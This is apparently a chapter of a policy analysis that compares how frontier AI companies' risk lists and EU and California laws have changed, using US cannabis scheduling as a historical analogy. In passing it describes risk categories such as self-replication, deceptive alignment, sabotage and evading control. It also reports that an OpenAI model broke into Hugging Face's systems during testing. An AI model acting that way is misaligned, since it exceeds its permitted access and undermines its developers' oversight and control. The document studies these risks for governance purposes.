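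The DEA's main reason for refusing was that nobody had proved that cannabis works as a medicine. Schedule I made that harder to prove. Researchers needed a special DEA registration, and from 1968 until 2021 they could legally get the plant from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi. The farm was under contract to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which mainly studies the harm that drugs do. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow a second supply. A DEA judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA rejected his application in 2009.

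Some of the DEA's criteria for medical use were circular. In 1991 an appeals court noted that the agency seemed to expect things a Schedule I drug could hardly have, such as general availability and use by a substantial number of doctors. The DEA replaced these criteria in 1992 with a five-part test that required adequate and well-controlled trials. Petitioners later cited more than 200 published studies, but in 2013 the same court ruled that the DEA could reasonably insist on larger trials like those drug companies run.

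Besides the obstacle of Schedule I, few companies would pay for large trials of cannabis, because a plant that people have grown for thousands of years is hard to patent. A company with its own product could overcome these obstacles. In 2018 the British firm GW Pharmaceuticals won FDA approval for Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine that it extracts from cannabis. The DEA then put certain approved cannabidiol products in Schedule V, as Mondaq's *DEA final order creates federal pathway for medical marijuana* describes. But the plant itself had no owner to act as a sponsor in Katz and Shapiro's sense.

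In 2023 the health department worked around the lack of trials by using a different standard. It considered whether licensed practitioners had wide experience of using cannabis as medicine, and whether some credible science supported at least one use. It found that 30,000 practitioners were authorized to recommend the drug to more than six million patients. Those patients lived in states that allowed medical use despite the federal category, starting with California in 1996. Opponents objected to the new standard during the 2026 hearing, and a DEA lawyer replied that they could not challenge it there, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*.

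AI risk lists could create only a milder version of this problem, because no law stops anyone from studying dangers the lists omit.

### Whether politics explains the delay better

A simpler explanation is that the officials in charge did not want to reschedule cannabis. A judge recommended the change in 1988, and they ignored the recommendation. In 2026, the acting attorney general rescheduled medical cannabis products 126 days after a president asked for it, using a power to reschedule drugs to meet treaty obligations without waiting for a hearing. That power had been in the Act since 1970, but in the 1970s the government had cited the treaty as a reason not to act. If one official can make the change in four months, the difficulty of switching does not explain why the category lasted for half a century.

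Public opinion also fits this account. Gallup found that 12 per cent of Americans supported legal marijuana in 1969, and it did not find a majority in favour until 2013. Pressure to reclassify cannabis grew over time, whereas under a strict theory of lock-in, leaving a category should become harder every year.

The history of other drugs supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. According to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, the watchdog found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. The watchdog's report made no finding about cannabis, and agreement between two agencies does not show that drugs move easily from one schedule to another. But if the DEA usually follows medical advice, much of the delay came from the health officials who advised it to keep cannabis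 in Schedule I in 2001, 2011 and 2016. They were applying the standard that called for well-controlled trials.

Politics alone cannot easily explain why the states changed their laws so much sooner than the federal government, because the same voters lived under both. Californians could change state law by ballot. To change the federal schedule, a petitioner had to persuade an agency whose staff enforced the existing category, and the agency could win by showing that evidence was lacking. If Congress had put cannabis in Schedule II in 1970, opponents of medical use would have had to make the case for moving it, and a lack of evidence would have counted against them.

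Pierson would not accept the choice between the two explanations, since he expects increasing returns to be strongest in politics. For cannabis, politics seems, roughly, to have decided when the category moved, while the rules attached to the category made it easy for officials to refuse to move it for so long. This is good evidence that an early category can last for decades even if it was meant to be temporary, and weaker evidence that nobody could have changed it.

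The 1970 advice on cannabis referred to studies that would settle the question, but the Act did not require anyone to reopen it when those studies were finished. The regular review requested by the chairs of the European chapter on AI would require the Commission to reconsider its own four categories.

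## How AI companies' risk lists have changed since 2023

An AI company can change its risk list without a petition, a hearing or a vote in Congress, and the three companies with the longest records have all done so. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. OpenAI has published two, and it announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the second.

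The log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records each change and usually the reason for it. OpenAI gave its reasons in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives the dates of its versions, and the AGORA database of AI policies summarises the early ones in entries such as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In the table, "replication" means an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running.

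| Date | Version | Change to the list | Reason or purpose the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First policy, with numbered AI Safety Levels; replication triggers stronger safeguards | To have some threshold while it studied the threats |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Added automated AI research; reduced replication to a checkpoint for further tests | AI research could speed up unpredictably; replication at the original level did not need stronger safeguards |
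| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Split AI research in two; added a second CBRN threshold, for help to state programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than its current safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Same categories; narrower security standard | The threats did not justify protection against sophisticated insiders |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks; split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel; added sabotage by AI; merged the AI research thresholds | Other companies' behaviour and the rigidity of fixed levels; no reason for the dropped risks |
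| Apr–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Redefined automated research twice and novel weapons once | To match the threats it had in mind |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI beta | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | The smallest set of warning signs for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Kept cybersecurity; moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research tier; split autonomy; removed persuasion | Five new criteria for the main list |
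| Aug 2026 | OpenAI rewrite | Announced, without a new list | To suit more capable models |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research | To identify and reduce severe risks |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Added deceptive alignment, meaning AI that hides its real aims | To detect and monitor such deception |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation; widened misalignment | To single out the threats that need the strictest treatment |
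| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Same categories; added earlier warning levels | To act before a risk becomes critical |

### Nuclear and radiological weapons leave the main list

In 2023 OpenAI put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into one category. It said it grouped risks partly for efficiency and partly to keep the list compact. It already recognized that the four differed, writing that the material requirements for biological and chemical weapons were "not as onerous" as those for the other two.

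In April 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for what it calls Tracked Categories. To qualify, a danger must have a plausible path to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities behind it. The danger must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same thing with the tools of 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

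OpenAI did not say which criteria nuclear weapons failed, but it gave two reasons for moving them. A working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and special equipment, which makes the path to harm less plausible. OpenAI also said that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. So despite their destructive power, nuclear weapons left the main list partly because the company could not test for them properly.

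Moving nuclear risk from its tracked dangers to its Research Categories changed what OpenAI commits to do about it. For a tracked danger, OpenAI tests every model its policy covers and will not release one that reaches the "High" threshold without adequate safeguards. Research Categories have no such thresholds, but OpenAI promises to study how the harm might happen, develop tests and publish summaries where it can. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and says it will consult the US government. Within the remaining chemical and biological category, it gives priority to biological tests and uses them to judge the whole category.

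Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk list altogether. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, note that the company gave no explanation. They suggest that it may now think AI is unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe with these weapons.

Anthropic kept the lower of its two weapons thresholds almost unchanged. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The upper threshold changed more. In 2025 it covered help to moderately well-resourced state programmes. By July 2026 it covered a well-funded team that could use a model to replace specialists whose skills only a few hundred people have, and so develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as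 COVID-19's.

Google DeepMind instead broadened its category, from biosecurity in 2024 to all of CBRN by September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps CBRN. All three companies still track biological and chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind uses CBRN as a category in its policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each broke up an awkward category in under three years, mostly by editing a document that they alone controlled, whereas psychiatrists have kept ten badly fitting personality disorder categories for more than forty years.

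### How Anthropic retired its safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted both models and safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a higher level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards ready or pause. According to Williams and Freund, many other companies modelled their policies on this one.

Anthropic loosened the system in stages. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for safeguards, with separate capability thresholds that determined which safeguards a model needed. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because these could miss new dangers, and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds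 "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped using levels for future models. It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has, such as classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. For future models, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against theft and restrictions that users cannot easily get around, but a developer could make the case in another way.

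Anthropic said that a fixed list of controls for abilities nobody has yet seen is "overly rigid". It also admitted that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and it would prefer that outside bodies judge the arguments.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make these arguments, but says it cannot promise to do so alone. It commits to making a strong argument if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it promises to match their level of protection. In other cases, it makes the weaker promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, pursue published safety goals and issue regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models.

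In terms of Arthur's model, this suggests that companies gain little from sharing a structure, since Anthropic abandoned the levels even though others had imitated them. The company's own effort seems to matter more. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the rewrite he led, stresses, as Williams and Freund report, how much effort the ASL-3 protections took to build. Anthropic kept those protections and dropped the levels that existed mainly on paper.

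### The same heading with different contents

Automated AI research has been on Anthropic's list since October 2024, but Anthropic has defined it in at least five different ways. In March 2025 it split its original threshold into two, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026 it merged them into a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

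Under the July definition, a model can reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold can also be reached if Anthropic sees or expects two years of AI progress in one, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, training becomes 9 times as effective in a year. Two such years of progress in one would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

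The July version also settled a harder case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools keep it at the usual pace. The tools have then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not count this because it wants to detect an increase in the total pace.

OpenAI tracks the same danger under the name "AI self-improvement", but its highest threshold is different. A model can reach it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. AI-driven progress at three times the normal rate could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test. A comparison of headings alone would miss this difference and the fact that much of the category's substance is still changing.

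### OpenAI's announced rewrite

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it expected to update the document again before any model reached the highest level, "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Under the policy, OpenAI was to halt further development at that point until it had specified suitable safeguards.

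In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, after another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, it announced the rewrite in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run for such models on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security.

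According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023. This is true of the general design, but OpenAI had reorganised the categories in 2025. The August announcement was mainly about how to monitor, align and contain a model throughout its training, whatever danger the model poses, and did not name any category that the company would add or drop.

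On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a safety case before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI was still working on a framework for producing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards arguments about risk, although neither has stopped listing dangers. A gap in the list would matter less if a safety case had to cover everything a model might do. But people still have to decide which dangers the argument should address, and they may well start from the existing categories.

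### Revisions that critics call weaker promises

Some critics worry more about how easily companies can change their risk lists than about companies being stuck with old ones. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 rewrite removed that language. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

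Anthropic argues in its defence that safety depends on every developer, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if competitors made none. Williams and Freund reply that many people understood the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

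OpenAI's 2025 revision had a similar reception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better organised but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", and complained that it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The revision also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor.

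The critics are right that a revision can serve the company that makes it. A category can disappear because the evidence changed, because nobody could build a test for it, or because the safeguards it required were expensive. OpenAI published its reasons for its decision on nuclear weapons, so readers can assess that decision, but they can't do the same for Anthropic's removal of nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. Anthropic's policy had treated cyber operations as an ability under assessment, never as a formal category, so removing them did not eliminate an existing threshold.

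### Twelve policies compared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies that had published one by December 2025 and the dangers that each policy covers. A count from that list gives twelve companies, nine of which also had capability thresholds. The exceptions were the Korean company Naver, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

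| Danger | All twelve policies | The nine with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 9 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | 2 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 |

A few of these counts depend on judgement. Naver mentions biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse, and excluding Naver would lower the first total to 10. Cohere lists malware, and counting that as cyberattack would raise the cyberattack total to 11. A broad reading of loss of control would include Magic's category for autonomous replication and Microsoft's for advanced autonomy, raising that total from 3 to 5. METR's list leaves out OpenAI's research tier, which includes AI that undermines its own safeguards.

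Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changes the totals again. If the other eleven policies stayed the same, the number covering cyberattack would fall from 10 to 9, and the number covering misalignment would rise from 3 to 4 because Anthropic now covers AI systems that sabotage the work of the company using them.

These totals broadly agree with the three "domains of consensus" (CBRN, cyber and autonomy) that the Frontier Model Forum published in June 2025. All six Forum members in METR's comparison covered biological weapons and cyberattack, five covered automated AI research, and only Google covered manipulation.

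The members agreed less than the consensus's headings suggest. When the Forum published the consensus, OpenAI had already moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list, and Meta's policy covered only chemical and biological weapons. Eight months later, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons too. Of the six members, only Google, Microsoft and Amazon still listed all four kinds of weapon in the policies METR compared or in later versions. Anthropic also no longer follows the consensus on cyberattack, but it still fits the Forum's description of members covering at least two of the three domains, because it covers biological and chemical weapons and automated research.

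### Why the core has lasted

After three years, biological weapons are the most stable item on the companies' lists, followed by cyberattack and then automated AI research. Companies have added, dropped or changed the tier of nuclear weapons, manipulation, misalignment and autonomy. The stable items could have lasted because companies chose them early or copied one another, or because the dangers are real.

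Early inclusion alone seems to do little to keep a category on a company's list. OpenAI listed persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, while Google DeepMind began without the similar category of manipulation and added it five months after OpenAI's decision. Autonomy did not lock in either, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with some version of it, as they did with cyberattack. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint, OpenAI divided it and moved most of it to the research tier, and Google DeepMind no longer had it as a heading by late 2025.

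The companies certainly copied from one another. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first. OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that its five criteria drew partly on Meta's policy. The twelve lists are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much weaker. Suppose a team of drafters would include biological weapons nine times in ten if they truly belong on the list, and half the time if they do not. If twelve teams decided independently and eleven included them, the evidence would favour their belonging by

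(0.9¹¹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹² ≈ 129 to 1

If the companies all worked from one original list, their agreement would count for little more than a single inclusion, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. The real figure lies somewhere between that and the figure for fully independent companies, and nobody knows how independent they were.

There is also direct evidence of danger. According to METR, OpenAI found that two of its models could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and that a later one, before OpenAI added safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level the company had defined. These findings come largely from tests that companies built because the categories were already on their lists, so they cannot show that neglected dangers are smaller, but they do show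 that the original drafters chose real threats. Anthropic removed cyber risks from its list a few months before these events, which suggests that companies' lists do not always follow the danger closely.

Biological weapons and cyberattack have probably stayed on the lists mostly because they are dangerous, while the companies describe them in such similar ways because of copying. The companies have revised their lists frequently for three years, and there is no sign yet that a category stays on a company's list simply because it was there first.

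The criteria for adding a risk category may be settling faster than the categories themselves. OpenAI's five criteria of April 2025 are nearly the same as the Forum's reasons for a short list, published two months later. Both favour sudden or irreversible harms, so they could exclude a danger that builds up slowly, such as a gradual concentration of power, no matter how much evidence there is for it. If companies keep these criteria, they could revise their lists every few months and still leave out the same kinds of harm.

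Companies are also losing the freedom to revise their risk lists on their own. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI has one too, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation, a danger that OpenAI had dropped from its own policy.

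## What happens when AI risk lists are written into law

Large AI companies now work with two sets of risk categories. They write one set themselves and can revise it at any time, while legislators and officials control the other. How long an outdated category could survive in the second set depends on who may change it and whether anyone has a duty to reconsider it.

### What the laws count as a grave danger

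The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists four named risks in an appendix, separately from the open-ended search for other risks. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks cover the help a model could give attackers.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the largest developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers only cases in which a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage, and does so in one of three ways, which the table lists beside the European risks.

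| Danger | European Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents | Giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks | Carrying out an attack with "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Loss of control | People cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" the model | Evading its developer's or user's control, or acting unsupervised in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
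| Manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful people | Not listed |
| Anything else | Companies must search for other risks | No duty to search |

"Cyberattack" covers different events in the two lists. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a power company, supervises it at every step and causes $2 billion of damage. The European drafters had this kind of case in mind, but it probably falls outside California's definition because of the human supervision.

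Legislators could not easily add manipulation to California's definition. A campaign that shifts an election over two years destroys no property, may kill nobody, and is not a single incident, so legislators would have to change the measure of harm as well as the list.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first approved it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

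The test of whether an AI's conduct would be a crime if a human did it appeared before any of these laws, in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Later drafters kept the wording, probably because people working to a deadline start from text that other lawyers have already argued over.

### How companies and lawmakers borrow from each other

The European, Californian and industry risk lists each gain some of their authority from the others. The European drafters wrote that they took international approaches into account when they chose their four risks. California requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum, which wrote the industry consensus, defends its categories partly by pointing out that governments acknowledge them.

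Companies also combine the legal texts. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover its duties in both California and Europe. Its entry on loss of control combines the European phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's language about evading a developer's or user's control and California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The framework also applies California's threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, to all four European categories.

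In November 2025, METR revised its template policy for AI developers to cover SB 53 as well as the European Code, which made it easier for developers to copy risk categories. A developer that uses the template always selects the four European risks for assessment. METR said the document did not represent "our recommendations absent regulatory requirements", so developers may adopt these categories from an expert organisation that has not endorsed them as the best list.

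### Who can change the categories

| Part of the law | Who can change it | How | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's four named risks | The AI Office, with companies free to refuse the new text | Update to the Code | At least every two years |
| "Systemic risk" in the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | New legislation | Regular evaluation by the Commission |
| Computing threshold for the most advanced models | European Commission | Delegated act | No fixed interval |
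| High-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring | European Commission | Delegated act | Every year |
| California's "catastrophic risk" | State legislature and governor | New statute | None required |
| Which models and developers California covers | State legislature and governor | New statute | Every year |

The four European categories are easier to change than most law because they are in the Code, not the AI Act. The Act requires the AI Office only to encourage and facilitate review "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) recommended regular reviews in an appendix, and the drafters asked for them again when the final text came out. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission promises a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027.

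A review of the Code does not have to lead to changes. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists new technology, emerging risks and enforcement experience as reasons for an update. The drafters had requested emergency updates, but the Commission says only that the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process".

Companies have some power over the result. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories will be invited to sign any updated Code and may withdraw at any time. If the AI Office added a category that companies disliked, some might refuse to sign. But a company outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and it must show in another way that it complies with the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the Code. It may therefore still have to explain its measures in the Code's terms.

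The Commission could make the Code harder for companies to avoid. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes a clause that lets the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". Companies' consent would then matter less, and officials would probably need another formal act to change its list of risks. In July 2026 the Commission still described the Code as voluntary.

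One way to change the AI Act is through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators have given it and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission (2025) says it can use these powers to adapt the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It can also adapt the Act's list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year.

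Only Parliament and the Council can rewrite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, though the Commission can report to them and propose changes. The original Act took three years, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024. But legislators had already amended it by 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so changing the definition would not necessarily take decades.

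### A yearly review that leaves out the dangers

SB 53 requires regular review of some of its definitions, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must consider new evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

The department will therefore consider each year whether 10^26 arithmetic operations is still the right threshold for training runs, and whether $500 million in revenue is still the right threshold for large developers. It does not have to consider whether manipulation belongs on the list, or whether the cyberattack category should cover attacks that people supervise. Even for the three definitions, it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

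The legislators probably expected the size thresholds to go out of date faster than the list of dangers, which is reasonable, since training runs grow every year. The law requires large developers to review their own frameworks yearly, but a developer that finds a danger missing from the statute can add it only to its own framework.

Legislators can amend the definition, and they passed SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction. But the law sets no date for reconsidering the definition, and nobody has the job of raising the question. American officials kept cannabis in Schedule I, a provisional choice, under a law that also set no date for review. Unlike Schedule I, however, SB 53 does not make it harder to collect evidence about the dangers it omits.

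The New York and Illinois laws make reform more work. Unless a statute gives an agency power to change a definition, only that state's legislature can change it, so a reformer who wanted the same new category in all three states would need three bills.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and then listed it again

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers, and OpenAI tested its models for it. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other three.

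On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address persuasion by using its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures deal with how models behave or how people use them, whereas the framework had measured models' capabilities before release.

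Experts disagreed about the decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, thought the decision ignored people at particular risk, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, said the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer category than weapons or cyberattacks.

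Three months later, the European drafters made harmful manipulation one of their four named risks. Signatories therefore had to estimate its probability and severity and set measurable tiers for it, and could not use other criteria instead.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three each have three tiers, with examples, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It estimates probability and severity only for the other three categories, and it repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

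The published framework is a summary, so it does not by itself show that OpenAI has broken the Code. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office the full version, which may contain more.

OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the European one. The European text refers to distorting "human behaviour or beliefs" and highlights long conversations in which people do not notice the influence. OpenAI's refers to the distortion of behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Investigators can look for such campaigns after a model's release, but they would have more trouble finding a model that changes its users' minds one conversation at a time without anyone directing it.

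Persuasion did not return to OpenAI's own policy at the same time. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. When the company judged in September that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber threshold, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, which leaves persuasion out. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August had not yet replaced that version.

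### Did the law preserve a mistake or correct one?

On one reading, the law has kept persuasion as a risk category even though OpenAI, the category's most experienced user, removed it after testing for it for more than a year. OpenAI's commitments under the law, mainly monitoring after release, are close to what it said it would do when it removed the category. So the law appears to have changed OpenAI's paperwork more than its practice. If regulators later insist on tiers, OpenAI may have to spend money on tests that it believes measure the wrong thing.

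On the other reading, the law has restored a category that a company was wrong to drop. OpenAI had a commercial interest in removing a risk that had scored higher than the others in its own tests, and a company is a poor judge of a rule that could delay its products. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as AI systems approach it. The European drafters had no product to release. Google DeepMind later added manipulation to its own policy even though it also releases AI products.

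The order of events fits the second reading somewhat better. If the law preserved an old category by inertia, the drafters must have taken it from early company lists. But they had another source, the AI Act itself, which bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The Code's phrase "strategic distortion" is closer to that ban than to OpenAI's word "persuasion". The drafters may still have looked at OpenAI's 2023 list, so this casts doubt on the first reading without refuting it.

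OpenAI's objection doesn't quite fit either reading, because the company disputes the method of measuring manipulation and has not denied that manipulation could do serious harm. The anonymous researcher also objected to the method. The Code currently requires capability tiers for named risks but lets companies use other criteria for unnamed ones. A reviewer could reasonably keep manipulation among the named risks and allow other criteria for it too.

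The next few years should help show which reading is right. If OpenAI and others develop useful tests or tiers for manipulation because the Code requires them to address it, the law will have corrected an error. If the entry is still exploratory after several yearly assessments and the AI Office keeps it without asking why, the category will have become a heading that stays because nobody has a reason to remove it.

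### Two lists inside one company

OpenAI's two documents differ on more than manipulation. The legal document sets its financial threshold at $1 billion, at most a hundredth of the threshold for the main list in OpenAI's own framework. It also restores the full CBRN heading, but its tiers still describe only biological and chemical threats. Listing nuclear and radiological threats therefore has little effect, because they have no thresholds.

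Different people also manage the two lists. OpenAI's safety and security leaders, among others, can propose changes to the legal document, but its legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Lawyers will naturally ask what the statute and the Code require, while the safety staff who work on the Preparedness Framework are in a better position to ask which dangers matter most.

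Anthropic separates the two more explicitly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. According to a footnote, the company uses "separate compliance frameworks" where laws such as SB 53 define such terms with specific thresholds. It wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it with every new obligation.

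California's definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, so Anthropic has to consider them in its California document even though its own policy no longer lists cyber operations.

### Does the split prevent lock-in?

A company that keeps its own risk list separate from the legal one can still revise its own. OpenAI can reorganise its safety work without waiting for a legislature, and Anthropic can redefine automated research three times in four months. In terms of Arthur's model, the difficulty of leaving a legal category matters less if the company never had to build its tests around it. Company lists could also show lawmakers how to improve the legal one. If several companies found a neglected danger, added it to their lists and developed good tests for it, reviewers in Brussels or Sacramento could copy the result.

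The same separation may leave the legal list unexamined. A compliance document can make an old category easier to tolerate, just as a crosswalk between taxonomies can help people who stay with the old one. A company that can satisfy a badly drawn category with two paragraphs has little reason to spend years lobbying to remove it, and may even prefer it to a new one that would cost more. The people who know that a category is wrong could also be working on the other document rather than the compliance document.

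A company that operates in several places has to cover every list that applies to it, which makes categories easier to add than to remove. As an illustration, suppose three jurisdictions list an obsolete danger and each has an even chance of dropping it within ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it, so that companies can too, is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

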